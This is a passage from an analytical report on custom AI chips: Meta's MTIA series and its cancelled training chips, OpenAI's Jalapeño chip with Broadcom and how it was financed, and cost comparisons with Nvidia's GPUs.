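Customers who buy the chips outright would be better evidence. In June 2026 Amazon confirmed it was discussing sales of Trainium to other companies' data centres, and in October Jassy said Amazon intended to start these sales at the end of 2027. Xie and colleagues trace the plan to December 2025, when Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. They think Amazon can undercut other chip sellers because those companies charge large markups. Supply may be the obstacle. The headline of Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links the decision to capacity at TSMC.

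Amazon is still buying heavily from Nvidia. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in December 2026 that it would install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Jassy had said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. If both rates held, a little under half of the new accelerators would be Nvidia's. Each Nvidia GPU does at least twice as much arithmetic as a Trainium3, so Nvidia would supply most of AWS's new computing power until Trainium4 arrives.

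## Meta's accelerators: production studies and cancelled chips

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has designed AI chips since 2020, mainly for its own services rather than for cloud customers. Its engineers have published a detailed study of one chip that works well, an accelerator for the models that choose which posts and advertisements to show users. Reporters have described several chips that Meta dropped, delayed or cut back, including one meant to train its largest AI models.

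### Why Meta started with recommendation models

A recommendation model predicts how a user will respond to a post, video or advertisement. Running the best model on everything a user might see would take too long, so Meta narrows the options in stages. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages. A retrieval model cuts about a million candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000. An early-stage model cuts those to a few hundred, and a late-stage model puts them in their final order.

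The late-stage model does the most arithmetic, but it rarely needs more than 2 billion operations per candidate. Ranking 100 candidates at that rate takes 200 billion operations, as many as a language model with 100 billion weights needs for one token.

Recommendation models are still large, usually 50 to 300 GB, because of their embedding tables, which make up about 90% of each model. An embedding table holds a row of numbers for every item of some kind, such as every post, and the model looks up only the rows it needs. A table covering 100 million posts, with 128 two-byte numbers for each, would take up 25.6 GB, but looking up one post would read only 256 bytes. An ordinary language model, by contrast, reads all its weights for every token.

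Recommendation therefore needs a lot of memory, but most of that memory can be fairly slow. The rest of the model is matrix multiplication, which is easier to do efficiently here than in decode because Meta knows all the candidates at the start and can score hundreds or thousands of them in one batch.

Meta ran most of this work on ordinary server processors until 2022. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021) explains that the company wanted something else because some models took up many tens of gigabytes even after optimisation, and more complex ones risked making users wait too long. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta also heavily used an Intel inference chip for a time before turning to GPUs. Meta explained in *MTIA v1* (2023) that it designed its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), because GPUs were not always efficient enough on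 its recommendation models.

### The first chip and the return to Nvidia

TSMC made the first chip, MTIA 1, on a 7-nanometre process. It could do 102.4 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and used about 25 watts, according to eeNews Europe. It had 128 MB of fast on-chip memory and used LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, instead of HBM. Meta's engineers presented it in 2023 at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* judged the chip mediocre based on Meta's own data. It compared well with alternatives on smaller recommendation models and badly on larger ones.

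By then Meta had already decided against using an in-house inference chip widely, according to a Reuters investigation (Cyprus Mail, 2023). Two sources said that by 2021 Meta's mix of server processors and its own chip was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more kinds of model. Executives cancelled a large rollout planned for 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. A later Reuters story, *Meta begins testing its first in-house AI training chip* (Interaksyon, 2025), adds that the chip had "flopped" in a small test deployment. Reuters does not name the chip, but TechInsights identifies it as MTIA 1, which is consistent with Coburn and colleagues' description of MTIA 1 as "experimental".

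The late switch to GPUs was expensive. According to an internal memo from September 2022, Meta's data centres needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, as well as liquid cooling, and the company would have to redesign them entirely. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance, the GPU orders, or whether it had abandoned the chip. Its spokesperson said the company had "a proven track record" in building infrastructure at scale.

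### A second chip without HBM

Meta announced its second chip, MTIA 2i, in *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024). The chip has a grid of 64 processing elements. Each contains two small programmable cores and several fixed circuits, including one for multiplying matrices. Meta kept the first chip's LPDDR memory to save money and power. It doubled the on-chip memory to 256 MB and more than tripled the peak speed, to 354 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

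LPDDR can deliver only about 205 GB per second, so the chip can do some 1,700 operations for each byte it reads, almost twice as many as Nvidia's Rubin. The chip gets most of its data from the on-chip memory, which is 13 times as fast as LPDDR. With LPDDR alone, most of its arithmetic hardware would probably stand idle. Meta's programmers arrange the work so that more than 95% of the memory accesses for matrix multiplication, and 40% to 60% of those for table lookups, go to the on-chip memory.

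This design does not suit language models. Coburn and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and allowed 600 milliseconds for the first token and 60 for each later one. MTIA 2i met the limit for the first token and missed the limit for the rest. A simple calculation shows why, if each weight takes two bytes:

14 GB ÷ 204.8 GB per second ≈ 68 milliseconds

Reading the weights alone would take longer than the time limit, no matter how fast the chip did the arithmetic. The engineers designed the chip before ChatGPT made language models a priority, and Meta uses GPUs for models that don't suit the chip.

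### The 44% saving

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i reduces total cost of ownership by an average of 44% compared with GPUs for the models that Meta has moved to it. That cost covers the hardware plus power, hosting and upkeep over its working life. A server with 24 of the chips does about as much work as one with eight GPUs. The table gives the paper's results for nine production models, with the GPU's score set at 1.

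| Arithmetic per candidate (million operations) | Work per dollar | Work per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| 57 | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| 91 | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| 105 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| 480 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| 600 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 940 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

These scores correspond to savings of 25% to 52%, with a simple average of about 39%. The 44% figure presumably gives more weight to the models that use the most hardware, or includes other models. On average, MTIA 2i did almost as much work per watt as the GPUs, so most of the saving must come from cheaper hardware rather than lower electricity bills.

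Outsiders can't check the cost figures, because Meta published no prices and did not name the GPU. The GPU may have been Nvidia's H100, because Meta used the Grand Teton server platform for both kinds of chip, and *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes Grand Teton as Meta's H100 server.

The performance comparison is more convincing. Meta served the same models on both kinds of chip in the same regions, split live traffic between them, and compared response times, error rates, accuracy and advertising revenue. In production, MTIA 2i's advantage was 5% to 90% larger than in tests that replayed recorded traffic. Meta has to keep spare capacity for busy periods, and a small chip wastes less when it is partly idle.

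### Problems that appeared only in production

LPDDR has no built-in error correction, and Meta's engineers did not know how often it would fail in a large fleet. They considered doing without correction, since recommendations are only statistical guesses. Then they examined 1,700 servers and found memory errors in 24% of them. They also flipped bits on purpose and learned that an error in the wrong place, such as the number of the table row to look up, could ruin the output. Protecting only the sensitive data was a poor compromise, and checking everything in software was too slow. Meta's product teams also warned that so many errors would overwhelm the staff who investigate anomalies such as a sudden drop in advertising revenue. Meta turned on error correction in the chip's memory controller, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%, a loss already included in the 44% saving.

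Another fault was in the chip's logic. In 2024 a tougher stress test made about 1% of servers lose their connection to a chip, and engineers then found the same problem in about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the server's memory, but the data was stuck behind earlier traffic that was waiting for the control processor. Meta avoided having to manufacture a revised chip by changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, so that the data stayed in on-chip memory. It released 23 firmware updates that year, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from other companies.

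The chip also ran faster and needed less power than Meta had expected. After testing about 3,000 chips, Meta raised the clock speed from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz, which increased throughput by 5% to 20%. After six months in production, it also cut the power budget for each rack by nearly 40%, because the original budget was based on models not yet tuned for the chip.

Meta hardly uses two features of its MTIA 2i chip: calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and skipping zeros in the weights. Each can double the chip's speed, and together they raise its peak from 177 trillion to 708 trillion operations per second. Most of Meta's models still use 16-bit numbers, because converting a model takes effort and usually speeds it up by only a few percent overall. Skipping zeros makes the predictions worse in many models.

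### Changing the model to suit the chip

The models also changed while engineers were tuning them. At first, one of Meta's five most important recommendation models did half as much work per dollar on MTIA 2i as on GPUs. Over the next eight months, the computation it needed for each candidate rose from 140 million to 940 million operations, and its designers added attention layers like those in language models. When Meta launched it on the chip, it did 1.8 times as much work per dollar there as on GPUs (1.7 in the comparison of nine models).

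Much of this improvement came from merging operations so that intermediate results stayed in on-chip memory. The engineers rejected one proposed change to the model because those results would have spilled into LPDDR, cutting throughput by 90%. Adding two small layers instead improved the predictions by a similar amount, and the results still fitted on the chip. This kind of co-design means adapting the model to the chip, so Meta gets the savings only if its model designers accept such limits.

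The programmable cores helped Meta run models it had not planned for. HSTU, a newer type of recommendation model, processes a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model processes text. Meta developed HSTU after freezing the chip's design, and some of the model's operations did not fit the fixed circuits well. Programmers ran some of these operations on the programmable cores and adapted a circuit meant for approximating mathematical functions to do table lookups.

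Meta can put this effort into a few models that use much of its capacity, but not into its many smaller ones. Automatic tuning software helps, though Coburn and colleagues call this an ongoing challenge. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) likewise lists programming difficulty as a drawback of custom accelerators, especially for companies that run them alongside chips from other vendors.

### From recommendation to language models

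In March 2025 Reuters reported that Meta was testing its first training chip, again in a small deployment and for recommendation models first. This was probably the MTIA 300, which was in production a year later.

Training a recommendation model requires a lot of communication because Meta has to spread the embedding tables over many chips, which exchange rows and updates at every step. A GPU handles this traffic with the same circuits that do the arithmetic, so each slows the other down. The MTIA 300 has 16 separate communication engines and has network connections inside the chip package. Meta (2026) says that communication slows the chip's arithmetic by less than 0.5%, compared with more than 20% on some GPUs. When 40 of the chips trained a model with 150 billion weights, communication was 3.9 times as fast as on an equivalent GPU cluster. Training as a whole must speed up by less. If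 the GPUs spent 30% of their time waiting for communication, for example, the whole job would run about 1.3 times as fast.

In its March 2026 roadmap, *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, Meta turned the series towards generative AI, including language models, and renamed the first two chips. The table combines the roadmap with the earlier history.

| Chip | Main purpose | Memory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
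| MTIA 100 (formerly MTIA 1) | Recommendation inference | LPDDR | Designed in 2020; Meta apparently cancelled its large rollout |
| MTIA 200 (formerly MTIA 2i) | Recommendation inference | LPDDR | In production since 2024 |
| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | HBM | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendation | HBM | Laboratory tests complete by March 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | HBM | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
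| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | HBM | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

The MTIA 450 has twice the memory bandwidth of the MTIA 400 but only 75% more arithmetic speed on 4-bit numbers, and the higher ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic favours decode. Meta reports a 25-fold rise in arithmetic speed from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, comparing 8-bit numbers on the older chip with 4-bit numbers on the newer one. The gains Meta gives for each generation imply that the change of format accounts for a factor of two.

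Meta says it can ship a new chip roughly every six months. Each design takes much longer than that. Meta says chips often reach production two years after designers forecast the workload. The company shortens the gap between chips by assembling them from separate dies that it can replace one at a time. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also use the same racks and network.

A Meta chip code-named Iris was due to enter production in September 2026, according to an internal memo that Reuters saw in July. *Meta startet Produktion von neuem KI-Chip im September* (trend.at, 2026) reports that six weeks of testing had found no major problems and that Meta declined to comment. *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (The News International, 2026) describes Iris as part of a four-generation plan. Iris may be the MTIA 450, since the dates would fit, but that is a guess. The memo is good evidence that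 the chip existed and had passed its early tests, but it does not show that production began on time.

### Olympus, Rivos and Phoebe

Meta has had much more trouble designing a chip to train its largest models. In September 2025 it bought Rivos, a start-up developing its own GPU. A Meta vice president confirmed the purchase on LinkedIn, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the company's own chip work was going too slowly, according to *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

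Meta planned to use Rivos's technology in Olympus, a chip for training its biggest AI models. Citing The Information, Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* that by late February 2026 Meta had scrapped its most advanced training chip because of design problems and moved to a simpler one. Ma and colleagues say that the design of Olympus's package and surrounding system was too ambitious and that its software was far from ready.

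Meta then focused on Phoebe, a chip that could handle only smaller training jobs. The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working*, from June, draws on accounts from 11 current and former employees. It reports that Meta removed or scaled back several of Phoebe's features and moved the planned tape-out from the first to the second quarter of 2027. Less than six weeks later, Ma and colleagues put the tape-out in 2028 and wrote that some people at Meta thought the company might cancel Phoebe too. Either the schedule had slipped again or one of the reports is wrong.

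Technical difficulty was only part of the problem. Some Rivos engineers waited about three months for meaningful work, and in May Meta laid off more than a quarter of the 450 who had joined. Meta reviews employees' individual results every six months, which suits software projects better than chip projects that take years. An experienced chip company might have done better with the same design.

Meta told The Information that its chip programme was "executing strongly", that changing a chip's features was standard industry practice, and that it had to revise its plans as it learned what its AI models needed. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, had already told investors that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well", according to Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*. Tan's statement does not contradict the reports of a cancellation,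 because Broadcom is Meta's partner on the MTIA series and its shipments could continue whatever happened to Olympus. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in March that the company still planned to design chips for training AI models "eventually".

Meta may have stopped another project in 2026. SamMobile (2026) cites a Korean media report that Samsung had suspended work on a custom chip for Meta at Meta's request, with no reason given.

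### How far the success with recommendation carries over

Meta still buys most of its accelerators. In February 2026, it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and up to 6 GW of AMD's GPUs in a deal worth more than $100 billion. It also reportedly agreed to rent Google's TPUs. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was rolling out more than 1 GW of its own chips. Meta expects to have 14 GW of computing capacity in 2027, according to *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* (Wang, 2026). One gigawatt would be about 7% of that, but the share should be higher if the MTIA 450 and 500 arrive on schedule.

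MTIA 2i succeeded at a narrow task, but the task wasn't very stable, since one of the chip's main models needed almost seven times as much arithmetic after eight months. Meta's control over the task probably mattered more than stability. Meta owned the models, so it could change them to fit the chip, measure the effect on advertising revenue, and keep any model on GPUs if it still didn't fit. But this didn't guarantee success, because MTIA 1 had the same narrow task and the same advantages and apparently failed.

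Meta would have had less room to compromise with Olympus. Training a frontier language model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a weak chip would delay the whole model. Researchers competing with OpenAI and Anthropic would also be reluctant to reject a better model because it didn't fit the hardware. Language-model inference is probably easier, because the model is finished before it reaches the chip and Meta can switch one service at a time to its own chips. Meta has tested Llama on MTIA, but it has not published production results for language models comparable to its results for recommendation models. The MTIA 450 and 500 will be a better test of MTIA for language-model inference.

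Hardware tuned for recommendation can also make language models more expensive to run, even when Nvidia makes the chips. Meta ordered a custom version of Nvidia's GB200 server with one GPU per main processor instead of two, because recommendation models need more ordinary processing and memory. Ma and colleagues, who are openly critical of Meta's infrastructure managers, estimate that this raised total cost of ownership by 14% and say it left the language-model teams with worse machines than their competitors had. Meta bought the standard version of the next model, the GB300. But it has since asked AMD for a version of the MI450 GPU with half the computing silicon and memory stacks, again for recommendation. Ma and colleagues say that Meta's leading language-model researchers have no interest in using it.

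## OpenAI's chip with Broadcom: an announced design

OpenAI's chip programme is the closest precedent for Anthropic's. Google, Amazon and Meta already ran large data centres of their own when they began designing accelerators. OpenAI, like Anthropic, develops AI models and had no cloud business or earlier chip to build on. It unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026 and published measurements two months later. Jalapeño is now more than an announced design, but OpenAI has not yet shown it serving customers at scale.

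### From the first hires to the unveiling

Richard Ho leads OpenAI's hardware work. *Richard Ho*, a speaker's biography from Optica, says that he helped build several generations of Google's TPU and earlier co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools. OpenAI started hiring the chip team in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis report by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026). The company's work with Broadcom may have begun slightly earlier. *OpenAI x Broadcom*, an online summary of an OpenAI podcast from October 2025, puts the start about 18 months before the recording, in the spring of 2024.

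By September 2025 OpenAI's chip team had 40 people and planned to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025). This source is a podcast digest, so it is weak evidence for the headcount, but TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* confirms the process.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement in October 2025, covering enough custom chips to use 10 GW of power. RTÉ reported that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had also announced 6 GW of AMD's chips and at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI's own chips therefore made up well under half of what it said it would install. The design was nearly finished by the time of the Broadcom announcement, and OpenAI taped it out in November.

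### What the nine months cover

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño went "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months", which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. It also writes "from design to production in nine months" in a bullet point at the top of the same announcement. The bullet point is wrong by the company's own account, because tape-out comes before any chips are made.

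Nine months before November 2025 puts the start in about February 2025, some seven months after the first hires. OpenAI doesn't define "initial design" or say what the team did before it. Those seven months presumably included much of the architecture work, and Shan and colleagues say that design work began in the middle of 2024. In *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, Lorica (2026) mentioned to Ho having heard figures of 9, 16 and 19 months. The 16 months run from the first hires. The 19 months would fit a start in April 2024, about when the work with Broadcom reportedly began.

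| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| "Initial design", about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hires, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | about 16 months |
| First hires, mid-2024 | First chips in the laboratory, about May 2026 | about 22 months |
| First hires, mid-2024 | First deployment, planned for the end of 2026 | about 2½ years |
| First hires, mid-2024 | Most of the planned output, late 2027 | about 3½ years |

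Sixteen months is still very fast for a new team. OpenAI credits part of the speed to its own AI models and Broadcom's experience. But a company planning a first chip should budget time from the day it starts hiring, rather than from the day it later names as the start of the design.

Another tape-out followed the one in November. The chips that OpenAI tested in August were the first version, A0. A revised version, B0, was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt. They present the revision as an improvement and mention no fault in A0.

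### How the partners divided the work

OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI's announcement also credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation", the usual job of a design partner, and with the network switches. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, works on the boards and racks. Broadcom reports shipping the chips itself, so it probably also handles the orders to TSMC. OpenAI keeps the architecture and the software, which is close to the arrangement in which a partner completes the chip.

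### A chip built around its memory

Jalapeño is for inference only. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, on OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference, lists 216 GB of HBM4 (the newest generation of HBM), 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a peak of 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and a power rating of 700 watts. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is:

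13,400 trillion operations per second ÷ 15.4 terabytes per second ≈ 870 operations per byte

Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has about 1,170, and Nvidia's Rubin about 1,820. OpenAI's design therefore favours decode more than Google's does. Jalapeño can also read about 22 GB per second per watt of rated power, roughly twice as much as Rubin at its 1,800-watt setting. Jalapeño is weak at 8-bit arithmetic, performing only 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, about a fifth of Rubin's speed. OpenAI is betting that its models will keep working well with 4-bit numbers.

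A chip's response time depends on fixed delays as well as bandwidth. Tom's Hardware calculates that a rack of 128 Jalapeños could in theory read a model with a trillion 4-bit weights more than 2,000 times a second, but says real inference is far slower. This is partly because of fixed delays, as data crosses the chip or one core waits for another. A GPU hides such delays by giving each core plenty of other work, which is harder with a single user than with a large batch.

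OpenAI tried to shorten the delays instead. It divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own cores and its own nearby share of the HBM. If a matrix has 6,400 columns, for example, the software can put 100 in each slice. Each slice multiplies the incoming numbers by its own columns, so hardly any weights have to travel far, and a separate network on the chip combines the results. However, the software has to place the data well, and programmers write each kernel almost like assembly code, the most detailed level of programming. Some kernels run to 3,000 lines. OpenAI increasingly leaves that work to its coding model, Codex.

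The arithmetic units are systolic arrays that hold the weights in place, as Google's do. They handle smaller blocks than the TPU's arrays, so they waste less capacity on matrices that don't divide evenly into blocks.

OpenAI also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, the approach Amazon took with Trainium3SR. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between the two phases shifts during the day and as models change. Suppose an operator assigns 40 of 100 identical chips to prefill and 60 to decode, and prefill then grows to 60% of the work. The 40 prefill chips become the bottleneck, and about a third of all the chips sit idle. In a shared pool, any chip can take the next request, and the key-value cache doesn't have to cross the network between phases. Separate chips can still be better where demand is large and predictable.

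### From a promise to measurements

In June OpenAI promised performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art" but gave no number and named no rival. It said that samples were running one of its models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at the intended speed and power, and Broadcom put its name to the announcement. The announcement can establish that the chip exists, who worked on it and what its makers have publicly promised, but not how good the chip is. eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* pointed out that samples in a laboratory are not the same as chips handling real user traffic.

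OpenAI published results for Jalapeño in August, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It ran three open models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from the Blackwell generation. In each table cell, Jalapeño's figure comes first.

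| Model | Rival | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (prompts and answers) | Fastest speed for one user (tokens per second) | Shortest time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 | 1,459 against 535 | 1.03 s against 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 | 700 against 169 | 1.65 s against 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 | 694 against 182 | 1.56 s against 5.31 s |

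The choice of unit matters. OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for Nvidia's chips. Reversing that step for DeepSeek R1 gives the output per chip:

Jalapeño: 19,641 × 0.7 kW ≈ 13,700 tokens per second

GB300: 11,781 × 1.4 kW ≈ 16,500 tokens per second

Each Jalapeño therefore had about 17% lower peak throughput than each Nvidia GPU. Its throughput was about 23% lower on Kimi and 11% higher on GPT-OSS, where OpenAI used the older GB200 for comparison. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* finds some cherry-picking in the comparison. But tokens per watt is the right measure for a company that is short of power, and Shan and colleagues say that power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space. Jalapeño's lead in response time doesn't depend on whether throughput is measured per watt or per chip.

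Rated power is still a rough measure. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts in the tests, and OpenAI gives no such measurement for Nvidia's chips. The rating also excludes the rest of the system. Two racks with 128 Jalapeños and their host processors draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When Shan and colleagues compared chips by the total electricity a data centre takes from the grid, Jalapeño still came out ahead of Blackwell in almost every scenario.

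OpenAI says that Jalapeño delivers about 54 times the throughput of a GB200 on GPT-OSS when both give each user 535 tokens per second. That is the GB200's top speed, which it reaches only by serving one user at a time, while Jalapeño can serve many users at that speed. The ratio is accurate but not useful, because hardly anyone would run a GB200 that way.

Shan and colleagues give partial outside confirmation. They watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Because a chip can gain speed by calculating too imprecisely, they also checked that the models scored as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they did on Nvidia's chips. They did not run the full benchmark suite themselves, and all the numbers came from OpenAI. They call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", since Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already starting to reach customers. Jalapeño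 produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its published results from July, even though Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Both chips' software was still immature, so their ranking could change.

Several claims remain untested in public:

- **Agents.** OpenAI says the chip suits AI agents, which work through many steps with long, growing histories. The August tests used single questions. Shan and colleagues prefer a benchmark called AgentX, which has longer conversations and stresses more of the software, and they had seen no results from it.
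- **OpenAI's own models.** The company says Jalapeño's advantage is larger on its frontier models but has not published the figures.
- **Cost.** Hock Tan of Broadcom told investors that Jalapeño can run models at half the cost of a GPU, without showing the calculation.
- **Reliability.** In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and had yet to run enough of them to expose rare faults like those in Meta's MTIA 2i.

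### Status at the end of 2026

Broadcom shipped Jalapeños to OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 2 August, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's September earnings call. The shipments don't establish that OpenAI has deployed the chips. On the same call, Tan raised the question of whether customers would install chips on time, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* names unfinished data centres and scarce memory as possible causes of delay.

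OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its own fleet by the end of 2026. It expected only a limited number of systems that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI will gather reliability data with data-centre operators through January and that its next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. By early December OpenAI had apparently not announced that Jalapeño was handling customers' requests. It may be running a small pilot, but there is no public evidence of production use.

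OpenAI is keeping the chip for itself. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company has not ruled out a wider release but expects to be busy for a long time. A second generation was approaching tape-out in September and a third was in development. Neither chip replaces OpenAI's other suppliers, because the company still needs Nvidia's chips to train its models.

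### Paying for 10 gigawatts

The Information later reported that OpenAI and Broadcom announced their 10 GW agreement before they knew how OpenAI would pay for it. Unlike OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD, the agreement included no investment or shares, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss the financing. Fortune (2025) put the market price of AI chips at about $35 billion per gigawatt, or $350 billion for the full 10 GW.

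A financing problem became public in May 2026. The first phase would cost about $18 billion, and Broadcom would finance it only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, which summarises The Information. Microsoft would install its chips and rent them to OpenAI, so Broadcom could rely on Microsoft's credit rather than OpenAI's, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI manager, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message. Microsoft had not agreed at that point. In June Tan named Microsoft as a partner for data centres with the new chips. This suggests that Microsoft will host some of them but doesn't show that it bought 40%.

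The same report put chip production for all 10 GW at up to $180 billion. That is up to $18 billion per gigawatt, about half of Fortune's rate, so OpenAI seems to have expected a large saving before it had a working chip.

In June Broadcom found another source of money by setting up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to pay for more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Outside investors put up the capital for the equipment, and Broadcom may guarantee a modest part of the equipment's resale value. The first $35 billion went to a 1 GW installation for Anthropic. Broadcom mentioned no completed financing for OpenAI on the September call.

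OpenAI still officially aims for 10 GW by 2029, but the start looks slower than the announcements implied. In June Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres "beginning in 2026". By September Broadcom planned 1.3 GW for 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of that year's chips near the end of the year. Broadcom foresees more than 5 GW in 2028, from Jalapeño and its successor together. To reach its target, OpenAI would need up to 3.7 GW more in 2029 if the 2028 figure is in addition to the 1.3 GW, or up to 5 GW more if it is a running total.

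### How far the precedent fits Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chip programmes began in similar ways. Each company hired a leader from Google's TPU programme, planned to rely heavily on a design partner, and kept buying other companies' accelerators. Clive Chan has worked on both programmes. OpenAI's experience makes Anthropic's small team look less unusual. Anthropic had 15 people in November 2026, soon after its programme started, and OpenAI reportedly had 40 two months before tape-out. Forty people could not have done all the work on a chip like Jalapeño, but Broadcom's engineers shared it.

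Anthropic may be doing more of the work with suppliers than OpenAI did. Its job listings describe direct contracts with a foundry and packaging firms, and it has talked with Samsung. OpenAI used TSMC and apparently left most of the supplier dealings to Broadcom. If Anthropic contracts with suppliers directly, it could face delays that Broadcom handled for OpenAI.

The largest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is in the chips each could already buy. Until recently OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia's GPUs, with some Cerebras chips for inference, so Jalapeño gave it a badly needed alternative. Anthropic already runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's custom chips. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 GW of TPU 8i in 2027, almost four times OpenAI's planned Jalapeño capacity for that year, and another 10 GW in 2028. Earlier reports gave a figure of 3.5 GW. Anthropic's own chip would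 have to improve on those TPUs as well as on Nvidia's GPUs.

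## What custom chips save compared with buying Nvidia's

Most published figures on custom chips' savings come from the chips' designers. Meta puts its saving at 44%, Amazon claims 30% more work per dollar, and OpenAI measured its own chip's tokens per kilowatt. Outsiders have tested only a few of these chips, and two of their comparisons of the same TPU had opposite results.

### Opposite results for one TPU

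Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, divides each chip's peak arithmetic speed by its purchase price. It adjusts for number format, so that a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 offered 1.76 times as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and the GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.38 times as much as the H100, and Google's sixth-generation TPU, the v6e, offered 5.88 times as much.

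Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, found nearly the opposite. It ran Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens per second for each user and divided the rental price of the hardware by the number of tokens produced. According to Aigazine, a million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on the TPU v6e. That makes the TPU 4.8 times as expensive as the H100, whereas the earlier comparison found it 5.9 times as good value, so the two results differ by a factor of about 28.

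Much of the gap comes from whose costs each group counted. Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU, but what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU. It acknowledges that this makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Rental prices also cover buildings, power, staff and the cloud company's profit, and they depend on competition. Many cloud companies rent out H100s, while Google sets the price of its own TPUs.

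The rest comes from the difference between peak speed and the speed reached in practice. The v6e has only about 32 GB of memory, so even at one byte per weight Llama 70B has to be split across at least three chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Google had also tuned its TPUs mainly for its own models, and the public software for running other companies' models on them was much less mature.

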